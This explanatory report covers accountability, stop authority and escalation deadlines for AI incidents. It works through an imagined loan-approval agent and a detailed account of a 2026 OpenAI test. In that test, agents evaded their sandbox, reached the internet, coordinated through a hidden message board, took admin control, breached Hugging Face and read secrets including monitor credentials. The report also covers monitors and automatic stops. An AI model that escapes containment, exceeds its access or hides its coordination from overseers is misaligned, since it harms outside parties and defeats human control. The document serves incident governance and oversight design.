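# Accountability, Override Authority and Escalation Deadlines for AI Incidents

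## What has to be decided before an AI system fails

An organisation sets accountability, override authority and escalation deadlines before one of its AI systems fails. These arrangements settle who must answer for the system, who may reject its output or switch it off, how a warning reaches that person, and how soon they must respond. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions can repeat a mistake until someone with the power to act notices it. Time spent working out whose job that is adds to the harm.

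### Incidents, near misses and the organisations behind a system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions for use across borders in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. Harm from misuse counts too. The paper also allows for small incidents that add up to a serious one, which matters for systems whose individual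 errors look trivial.

A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm and did not. The OECD puts near misses in a separate category, "AI hazards", with other circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Incident counts do not always separate actual harm from near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public archive with human editors, includes cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026); until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed below 100. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. Both series count reported cases, and neither adjusts for the growth in AI use. The database also leans towards English-language media and prominent events. Its 55% rise in a year means that more organisations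 have had a failure to deal with, but it is weak evidence of whether any given system has become more or less likely to fail.

An AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds or supplies it and a deployer that uses it. When a hospital buys software for reading scans, the seller is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own staff is both. It is often unclear which of them should answer for a failure. Stanford HAI lists the "ill-specified ownership of AI systems" among the field's open problems.

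A governance programme is the standing set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026), a lawyer who runs a compliance firm, reduces it to three things: an inventory of every AI tool, a named owner for each with the power to suspend it, and a record of the checks on its output. Vincze sells such services, but the list is a sensible minimum, since nobody can stop a tool that nobody knew was running. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, an international framework, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 items that an incident report can contain, but they state that they give no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards, so each organisation has to work that out for itself.

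### One failure in five steps

An imaginary consumer lender has bought an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task and acts on the result without waiting for a person. The agent reads loan applications, checks payslips and sends out approvals and refusals day and night, about 40 an hour. Normally 12 of the 40 are refusals. At six o'clock one Friday evening, a large payroll company changes the layout of its payslips. The agent starts reading some salaries as zero, and refusals rise to 22 an hour, so ten people who qualify for a loan are now wrongly refused every hour.

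Some of them will lose a purchase or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. That is financial harm, so the lender has an AI incident. If the letters had waited in a queue and an employee had spotted the fault before they went out, it would have had a near miss. (For a real failure to stop a system, there is the test that OpenAI left running in June 2026.)

**Detection.** The lender logs every refusal, but nobody looks at the figures over the weekend. Call-centre staff take some angry calls on Saturday and treat each caller as a disappointed customer. An analyst first checks the figures at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours after the fault began. By then there have been about 630 wrongful refusals. The lender should have decided who watches the agent and at what hours. It should also have set a trigger in advance, a figure at which the person watching must raise the alarm. Without one, the analyst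 has to judge alone whether a refusal rate of 55% is a fault or a weak batch of applicants.

**Notification.** The analyst writes to the product manager named in the agent's documentation, who is on leave. The message reaches no one else for five hours, and 50 more refusals go out. The lender has to decide in advance who is told first, who is told next if that person does not answer, and how many minutes to wait. The provider should be told, because other lenders may be running the same agent. Regulators and applicants may also need to be told, in some cases by a date set by law.

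**Decision.** At two in the afternoon the head of lending and the head of IT discuss what to do. The head of lending is reluctant to switch off a system that handles 960 applications a day. The head of IT thinks the business should decide. They could leave the agent running while they investigate, have a person check every refusal before the letter goes out, or stop the agent. Stopping it would also affect customers, because the 18 people an hour it still approves would have to wait. At five o'clock they agree to stop it, after it has refused another 30 applications. Before the incident, the lender should have named one person who could decide alone, given that person a time limit, and chosen what happens to the agent if the limit passes without a decision. If the lender hasn't made that last choice, the agent keeps running by default.

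**Action.** The lender's staff now find that they cannot stop the agent themselves. It runs on the provider's computers, and the support contract allows the provider four hours to respond. By the time the agent stops, at nine in the evening, the total has reached 750. A deployer has to know who can physically stop the system, how long that takes, and who or what does the work in the meantime. It also helps to know if the system can be stopped in part. Stanford HAI recounts that in July 2025, xAI removed antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler that its chatbot Grok had produced, and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

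**Restart.** By Wednesday the provider has a corrected version, and the sales department wants it live that afternoon. The person who approves the restart should not have a bonus that depends on the number of loans sold, and has to know what evidence to ask for, such as a rerun of the 750 misread applications and a sample of ordinary ones. The lender also has to write to the 750 applicants and explain to its board why the fault lasted 75 hours. The person who must give the board that explanation may have taken no part in Monday's discussions, and could be the executive who, months earlier, approved the agent to run unmonitored at weekends.

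Of those 75 hours, 63 passed before anyone noticed the fault, and the lender spent the other 12 finding the right people, reaching a decision and carrying it out. Even if better monitoring had raised an alarm at eight on Friday evening, the lender would still have lost much of the weekend, because nobody on duty had the authority to stop the agent or knew how.

### Agreed deadlines, targets and measured times

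The provider's four hours come from its service-level agreement (SLA) with the customer. According to *Getting the right service level agreement*, guidance from BCS, the British professional body for computing, an SLA defines the service, sets the standard the supplier must reach, and provides some compensation, such as a credit, if the supplier falls short.

Telephone companies have included service level agreements (SLAs) in their contracts with corporate customers since the late 1980s, according to Capacity Media's *Service level agreements*. Beaumont (2017) traces SLAs to computer services delivered over a network, such as cash machines. The two accounts are compatible, and both also describe SLAs between departments of a single organisation. In AI policies, an SLA for human review is usually of this internal kind, in which one team owes another a response within a set time.

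The borrowing blurs a distinction that engineers find useful. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, separates three things:

| Term | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Service-level indicator | A measured quantity | On Monday, eight hours passed between the analyst's message and a decision |
| Service-level objective | A target for that quantity | Someone decides within one hour of a warning |
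| Service-level agreement | A contract, explicit or implicit, with consequences for meeting or missing the target | Someone decides within one hour, or a stated consequence follows |

Google suggests distinguishing a target from an agreement by asking what happens if the organisation misses it. If there is no explicit consequence, it is almost certainly a target, which is what most people mean when they say "SLA". By this test, a policy that a human reviews every warning within an hour sets only a target, unless missing the deadline has a consequence. That consequence could be a payment, but it could also be that the agent pauses whenever an hour passes without a decision, which requires no customer or contract.

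The wording of a deadline can also mislead. A promise to respond within four hours does not commit anyone to fixing the problem in that time. Averages can mislead too, because, as Google warns, they hide the slowest cases. Suppose the lender's staff answer 99 warnings in ten minutes each, but the hundredth arrives on a Friday evening and waits 63 hours. The average response time is just under 48 minutes, so the lender can truthfully report that it met a one-hour average target in a month when it wrongly refused hundreds of people.

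### How prepared organisations are

The most direct evidence on whether organisations have made these choices is the 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, governance, security and related fields. More than 3,400 such professionals worldwide answered the poll. ISACA (2026) released some of the results in March, and ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) followed in May. The figure for tested shutdown procedures comes from *The AI Security Gap*, Tamim Ahmed's commentary on the poll for ISACA.

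| Question | Do not know | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could your organisation halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% | Within 60 minutes 32%; longer 7% |
| Who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm? | 20% | Board or executives 28%; head of information or technology 18%; head of information security 13% |
| Is there a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems? | 39% | Yes, and the organisation tests it regularly 12% |
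| How do people oversee what AI systems do? | 20% | They approve most actions beforehand 36%; review some afterwards 26%; step in only when alerted 11% |

These figures show what individuals believe about their employers. An auditor may not know how fast the company could halt a system, even if an engineer there does it every month. Of the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know how fast their organisation could do it, and 21% said half an hour or less. ISACA (2026) suggests in its release on these results that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, but some of the respondents who did not know may work for organisations that could halt one sooner. The announcements also do not explain how ISACA recruited its respondents or how many of them share an employer, so 12% of respondents does not mean 12% of organisations. ISACA sells training and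 credentials in AI audit and AI security, and advertises them in the same announcements.

Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the respondents work in professions that an employer would expect to know about a shutdown procedure, and a wider sample of staff would probably know less. Ignorance of the procedure can also cause delays. If the analyst who finds the problem on Monday morning does not know who can halt the agent, the lender loses the same hours whether or not a document names that person.

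Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders by McKinsey and the AI Index team. Only 5% of organisations in 2025 had no business function with primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9% a year earlier. Part of the gap between that 5% and the 20% in ISACA's poll must come from surveying different people and asking different questions. But a company can also give AI governance to its information security department, the most common choice in the McKinsey survey, without anyone in that department knowing who would have to answer for 750 wrongful refusals. Among organisations in the survey that had been through incidents, the share that called their response excellent fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. These are self-assessments from a small group, since only 8% of organisations reported any incident in either year.

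## The OpenAI test that was not stopped in June 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had staff on call and a working alarm. Unlike the imaginary lender, which had to wait for its provider to switch the agent off, OpenAI was both provider and deployer and could stop the agents itself. Even so, 22 days passed between the alert that its staff investigated on 27 June and the day they began to stop the test.

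Most of the public record comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter announcement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also conducted an outside review. After six days on OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which would exclude the June decision. On either account, the review covered the agents, so there is little public evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements of what its staff knew and decided.

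### Late May: a team sees forbidden internet access

By 26 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet had found a way onto it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed instances of this and also saw an agent using an internal software store as a message board, where agents meant to work separately left each other notes.

So a team knew about this more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, if anyone. The company also does not say whether the team had stop authority (the power to halt a whole system or activity), and it cites no rule that required the team to report its observation.

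This trigger would have been easy to write because forbidden internet access either happens or doesn't, whereas the lender's refusal rate takes judgement to interpret.

### 27 June: on-call staff advise against a stop

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents in the test were using the software store to exchange messages and as a route to other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

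The staff investigated this alert, found the right cause and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* places it among several signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", but the staff did not miss it.

It is less clear who could have stopped the test. The word "advised" suggests that someone other than the on-call staff made the decision, but OpenAI does not say who. It may also be loose wording for a decision the on-call staff made themselves. OpenAI mentions no rule that would have forced a stop and gives no reason for the advice.

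The test may have continued because models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym. A security responder who is looking for an intruder and traces suspicious scanning to a hacking test may conclude that the test is working as intended. OpenAI later wrote, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it at first understood the Hugging Face breach "primarily as a security issue", and only afterwards as a case of models pursuing their tasks by unacceptable means. If staff saw the June alert the same way, they were checking for an intruder when they should have been checking whether the models' methods were acceptable. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not describe their reasoning.

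The wording also shows that the default was to continue. Staff asked whether they had to stop the test, found that they did not, and continued it without anyone having to show that this was safe.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the breach. OpenAI ran ExploitGym many times, and agents entered Hugging Face in later runs. Stopping one run would have helped only if someone had also delayed the next ones until staff understood what the agents were doing.

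### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software store and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

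That was a quick response, and it shows that somebody at OpenAI had the authority to switch off a piece of shared infrastructure on a Sunday. Nobody had acted as firmly eight days earlier, perhaps because a test whose agents are talking to each other is a less familiar problem than a compromised server and has a less obvious owner.

The people in charge on 5 July also lacked information that their colleagues had. A team had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Rebuilding the store wiped the board as a side effect, so the leaders removed the agents' means of communication without knowing it was there.

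Security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's announcement says the repairs were in place by then, but not who had restart authority (the power to approve putting a stopped system back into use) or what evidence that person asked for. It also records no order to pause the tests beforehand; they may simply have been unable to run while the store was down. The repairs dealt with the routes that responders had found. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

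### 8 to 19 July: a breach without an alarm

Agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI lists no internal alert from those days. The company already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task, on much of its training and most internal coding work. It concedes in the announcement that it did not run them on these tests, and no alert prompted anyone to consider stopping the run.

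On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, which had not yet discovered that the intrusion came from its own test, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, about 5 a.m. at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. All three alerts, in June and July, fell on a weekend, but OpenAI does not say whether that made a difference. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert by OpenAI's own timetable, though OpenAI describes this as "shortly after investigating the initial alert". During those hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had generated the alert.

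Even then, OpenAI stopped the work in stages. It blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model that had driven the breach. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Even a person with full authority to stop a model needs a list of the places where it runs.

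### What OpenAI leaves unsaid about authority

OpenAI's account does not name a person or post that could have stopped the test before 19 July, or that approved the restart on 7 July, though one may still have existed. The company refers to an "existing" AI Safety Incident Response Plan without saying when it took effect or what an on-call responder was supposed to do under it. It promises to "clarify" decision rights and, in the announcement, to write "clearer rules" on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This wording suggests that some rules existed but that staff could not rely on them.

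Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. That procedure suits decisions that people can prepare over days or weeks, but an engineer who gets an alert on a Saturday needs to know immediately whether to stop the test or whom to call.

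OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in the August announcement than in the August technical report. It writes in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the announcement that they "should have". It also concedes in the announcement that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Neither document identifies a rule that anyone broke, so it is unclear whether staff ignored an obligation or never had one.

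On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. The newspaper had seen messages, though the employees spoke anonymously. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

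If the report is accurate, unclear authority cannot be the whole explanation, because top executives had the power to slow the tests or demand better monitoring and chose speed. Naming someone who can stop a test does little good if that person's main concern is the release date. More documents may come out, because Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states have asked the company to preserve its records.

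### Fragmented ownership, and two other companies

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Abbas Raftari (2026) of Walsh College in Michigan compares the incident with others at Google and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and attributes them to "fragmented ownership". The people who ran the tests and the infrastructure, the security staff and the outside firms each had part of the information, and they made decisions within their own areas without combining what they knew.

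The dates at OpenAI fit Raftari's diagnosis of divided ownership well, but they also fit a narrower explanation. The same security team may have responded on both 27 June and 5 July, in which case ownership was not divided and the warning did not reach more senior staff. Raftari worked mainly from OpenAI's own report, so the diagnosis cannot independently confirm that ownership was divided.

Anthropic and Google had a different problem from OpenAI's. Anthropic's models reached real systems because an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test sessions. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which the review had missed because it left out some sessions. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three organisations in May during a test by Irregular, an outside evaluator.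 Google says the model stopped each time, though it was already inside by then. Raftari treats the Google findings as provisional because the company has published no technical report.

In Raftari's account, only OpenAI's staff investigated a warning and then left the test running. Raftari describes both the June alert and Anthropic's overlooked sessions as "detection without decisive escalation", but the phrase fits only the OpenAI case, because nobody had read Anthropic's sessions and so nobody could escalate them. The Anthropic and Google cases also raise the question of who is responsible for the boundary of a test when one company supplies the model and another runs the environment.

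For high-risk tests, Raftari proposes a named incident lead, one shared record of the evidence, and authority to pause related runs across teams. A security lead would have the authority to stop tests. Tests would restart only after staff had fixed the cause and a supervised attempt to break out again had failed. OpenAI describes no such attempt before 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet almost immediately.

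Raftari hypothesizes that stop conditions fixed in advance would shorten the time between detection and containment, and proposes testing this in matched exercises. The three cases make the hypothesis plausible but don't test it.

### The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

In August OpenAI set out new arrangements for its research tests. They had reached very different stages.

| Situation | What should happen | Status in August 2026 |
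|---|---|---|
| Monitors find worrying behaviour | Security and research staff receive a notification within 30 minutes | Goal |
| The alert is among the most severe | The system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment | In place |
| Paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | They pause the activity | Expectation |
| Paged staff do not respond "within a short period of time" | The test ends automatically | Planned |
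| A model tries to get past a boundary, or agents coordinate without permission | The severity level determines who must escalate and how OpenAI responds | In development |
| Someone must pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve restoration | A designated holder of the decision right decides | To be clarified; no holders named |

The pause rule is the most important change because it reverses the default. On 27 June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they must pause a test unless they can show that nothing is wrong. The system has 30 minutes to notify staff, who then have 30 minutes to investigate, so the pause should come within an hour of the monitors finding a problem. On 19 July, the same step took more than five hours.

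The rule might not have covered the June alert, because OpenAI applies it to severe alerts from chain-of-thought monitors and the June alert came from a network security tool. The company says its wider escalation protocol will cover other monitoring and reports from employees, but it was still writing that protocol in August. The term "false positive" is also open to interpretation. The responders in June had confirmed that the scanning was real, which should rule the term out, but someone could still argue that the alert was false because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

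OpenAI also expects a pause without enforcing one. It states no consequence for missing either 30-minute limit, so by Google's test both are targets. The planned automatic termination would settle what happens to a system when the deadline passes and no human has decided. Until OpenAI finishes it, a test will keep running if its monitors page an engineer who is asleep.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running at the time. That estimate may be too favourable, because during the investigation OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching exactly these behaviours. Even if the estimate is right, a page on 9 or 10 July would have come nearly two weeks after the alert of 27 June, which reached people who understood where it came from. The page would have prevented the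 breach only if the person who received it had then stopped the run.

### Updates since August

OpenAI has since automated more of the decision. In November it described *Control Room*, a central system that tracks research work with its models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. Monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the task directly. To stop a task, they send its identification number to Control Room, and the system refuses the task's next request for model output. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all such requests are refused until it is working again. By 10 November it covered all of OpenAI's research work on frontier models, its most advanced, and the company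 was extending it to the rest of its research work.

A central record of this kind would have helped in late July, when staff were still finding versions of the model that they had not shut down. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. On 27 June the staff decided not to stop, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

The conditions for continuing have also become stricter, at least on paper. In its 28 September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. This proposal applies to training, whereas the 7 July restart involved tests.

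OpenAI's latest statement of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the agents carried on for weeks. Under the new rule, the training would stop without anyone having to decide.

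## Named accountability

Named accountability means that an organisation identifies in advance the person or post-holder who must explain and answer for a given AI system. An automatic stop can remove the need for someone to decide on a Saturday whether to shut a system down, but someone must still explain afterwards why it was running and why its safeguards failed. OpenAI has not said who had to do that for the test it let continue in June.

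### An obligation to explain

Several studies of AI have borrowed their definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a manager, a board, a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition is narrower than the way companies often use the word, to mean little more than trustworthiness.

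At the imaginary lender, the actor could be the executive who approved running the agent unmonitored at weekends, and the forum is the board. The directors ask why nobody was watching during those 75 hours. They decide whether the approval was acceptable, and they may cut the executive's bonus or put someone else in charge of the agent. The board would have information without accountability if the executive could send a memo and decline to answer questions, or if the directors' judgment could have no consequences for the executive. Bovens requires only that consequences are possible. They can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can be rewards.

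By this definition, publishing an account of an incident is not enough for accountability. OpenAI's technical report gave the public a lot of information about the Hugging Face breach, but readers cannot make the company say who approved the restart on 7 July. Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena and may be able to compel an answer.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official or organisation. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) find that technical work on "accountable AI" often treats the virtue as a feature of the software and overlooks the organisations responsible for that software. Good logs may help the lender's executive explain a failure, but the executive is still the one whom the board can question and whose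 bonus it can cut.

An accountable person need not do the work. The lender's analyst is responsible for checking the refusal rate, while the executive answers for whether anyone checks it at weekends. Legal liability is separate. It determines who must pay compensation or a penalty, and it often falls on the company. The lender might owe its applicants money even if no employee did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability.

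Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. An accountable executive can answer every question, show that the precautions were sensible, and still not be blamed. A company can therefore assign accountability in advance but not blame, because blame depends on what people go on to do. Hindsight can also distort judgements of blame.

### Many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, so many people have usually contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that both obvious responses fail, because punishing individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, and punishing only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

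Thompson still thinks that individuals get away with too many excuses. One is that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that were a valid excuse, everyone involved could use it and nobody would be responsible. Another is that executives did not foresee a particular mistake. They are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. If the New York Times report about OpenAI is accurate, OpenAI's executives would struggle to plead ignorance, since two employees had warned them.

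Even so, individual faults often look small compared with the harm. The lender's analyst, its two department heads and the provider each added only a few hours' delay, and it would be odd to hold any one of them responsible for 750 wrongful refusals.

Thompson would make particular people responsible, in advance, for monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its weak points. If they neglect that job, they are to blame for the neglect, even when many others contributed to the disaster. They need both knowledge and independence, which are hard to combine. The lender's head of lending knows the agent well but depends on its sales, while an outside director doesn't depend on them but may not know how the agent reads a payslip. Thompson also concedes that this solution to the problem of too many hands adds more people.

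Bovens says a forum can deal with the same problem by holding the whole organisation to account, starting with the most senior official, picking any member, or judging each person by their own contribution. Naming one owner for an AI system is closest to starting with the most senior official. The board has somebody to question at once, but Bovens warns that this person's punishment can be out of proportion to their part in the failure. The named owner should therefore have to explain everything that happened with the system, but any penalty should depend on what they did or failed to do.

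### Hands in several companies

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computer systems, which groups usually build, often with components from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues argue that it has since become harder, because many AI products now depend on services that other companies continue to run and control. Their example is university exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. A university that buys it may know little about a company two steps up the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each organisation can see its "accountability horizon".

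A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an organisation gives a language model before any user types a word. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in a chain can add its own prompt, which may change the model's behaviour considerably, but sees only the part it wrote. If two instructions are harmless separately but cause a fault together, neither company can find the cause alone.

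Companies also have reasons not to look for harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that they may take responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. In the lender's case, the payroll company could say it was entitled to change its payslips, the provider could say nobody had warned it, and the lender could say it had not built the agent.

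*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. On that basis the payroll company is not responsible, since it contributed to the failure without knowing about it or being able to prevent it. The provider could have tested the agent on unfamiliar payslips, and the lender could have monitored refusals, so each should name an owner for its own part. The principle does not determine how to divide the cost between them, but an applicant should not have to wait until they agree. Because the lender refused the loan, it should answer to the applicant and resolve its dispute with the provider afterwards.

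Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can be accountable, however hard anyone tries. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 warning signs, such as responsibility spread too thinly and an AI system that cannot bear consequences. They applied the list to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

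That is a real gap, but Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw as a compelling illustration, so their count does not show how common such gaps are. Their claim also applies only under the current arrangement, which would change if every agent had to have an identifiable operator. An organisation can adopt that rule for the agents it deploys without waiting for anyone else.

### RACI charts and autonomous agents

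Many organisations divide up work with a RACI chart, a table of tasks and roles. R marks whoever is responsible for doing a task and A the one person accountable for it. C marks people to consult beforehand, and I people to inform. The lender's chart might look like this:

| Task | Analyst | Head of lending | Head of IT | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the refusal rate | R | A | I | I |
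| Switch off the agent after an order to stop | I | I | A | R |
| Correct the reading of payslips | C | I | A | R |
| Write to wrongly refused applicants | R | A | I | |

The provider does some of the work, but the accountable person (A) is still at the lender, because the lender's board needs someone it can question. Filling in a chart like this before the incident would have exposed some gaps. For example, whoever completed the first row would have had to ask who checks the rate on a Sunday.

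A RACI chart covers planned work, so it has no row for wrongly refusing 750 people. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that an agent's harmful action fits no standard RACI chart, because the fault may lie with the model, whoever wrote its prompt, the owner of a tool it used or the manager who approved it. Iyer would therefore assign owners to the places where failures arise as well as to components. One owner would answer for the behaviour of the outside tools an agent relies on, another for the agent's whole sequence of actions, and another for the point where a different team uses its output.

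Iyer uses Robodebt to illustrate the danger at that last point. This Australian government scheme treated people's average income as their actual income each fortnight, and it raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts. The calculation was simple arithmetic, but a team that receives an AI system's output can make the same mistake of treating an estimate as fact.

The evidence for Iyer's wider argument is thin. Iyer scored model teams against invented scenarios and did not observe real ones. The main result also depends on the premise that teams working with agents have no named owners for these areas, and it disappears if they do. Iyer acknowledges this and cites public incidents to support the premise. In one, from 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate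 legal entity. The ruling did not decide which manager should be accountable within the company.

A chart can cover that too, by adding a row for everything the agent does in service and putting a single A in that row. Investigators would still have to work out what went wrong, but the board would know whom to ask. Iyer's objection is therefore sound for charts that list only planned tasks, but weaker when a chart includes the system itself.

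### What the named person needs

Naming an owner in a register does not make that person accountable if they have a good excuse when something goes wrong. The two main excuses Thompson identifies, ignorance and compulsion, suggest that the owner needs enough information to know about a problem and enough authority to act on it.

An owner who never sees the warnings can fairly plead ignorance, so the owner must receive alerts, complaints and test results, including unwelcome ones. On 5 July the people in charge of OpenAI's response did not know about the agents' message board, though some of their colleagues had seen it. An owner who lacks money or authority can say they had no choice. The lender's executive needs a budget for weekend monitoring and the power to stop the agent without first persuading a colleague. That power does not work in practice if the provider has four hours to respond.

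Other excuses are about the limits of the job. "That wasn't mine" is reasonable if the register lists only "lending AI", so the entry should specify the system, its versions and its uses. "I was away" is reasonable if there is no deputy with the same powers, as when the lender's product manager was on leave. To address "It was before my time", a handover rule should require the old owner to pass on a written list of open problems and remain accountable until the new owner accepts them.

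Organisations also have to decide whether to name a person or a post. A register of names goes out of date as people leave. A post remains when its holder leaves, but it can be vacant or abolished, and then an alert addressed to "Head of Model Risk" reaches nobody. Recording both is safer, along with the date the present holder took over. The record will then also show who held the post when someone approved the system.

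A committee brings together more knowledge than a single owner, and an executive with a sales target finds it harder to push a bad decision past several colleagues. But a committee is slow to assemble outside working hours, and each member can blame the others afterwards. Bovens thinks that collective accountability suits only small bodies of equals, such as cabinets. A sensible compromise is to let the committee advise or object while one person decides and answers for the decision. In ISACA's poll, the most common answer to who would be responsible for harm was "board or executives", which does not identify a specific person.

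### Rules that require a name

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, for financial firms, meets several of these conditions. Parliament created it after the 2008 banking crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm's application includes a statement of responsibilities that lists the parts of the business that person will manage. Banks and the largest other firms also keep a map of how these statements fit together, and must take reasonable steps to give a new manager the information the job requires.

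If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

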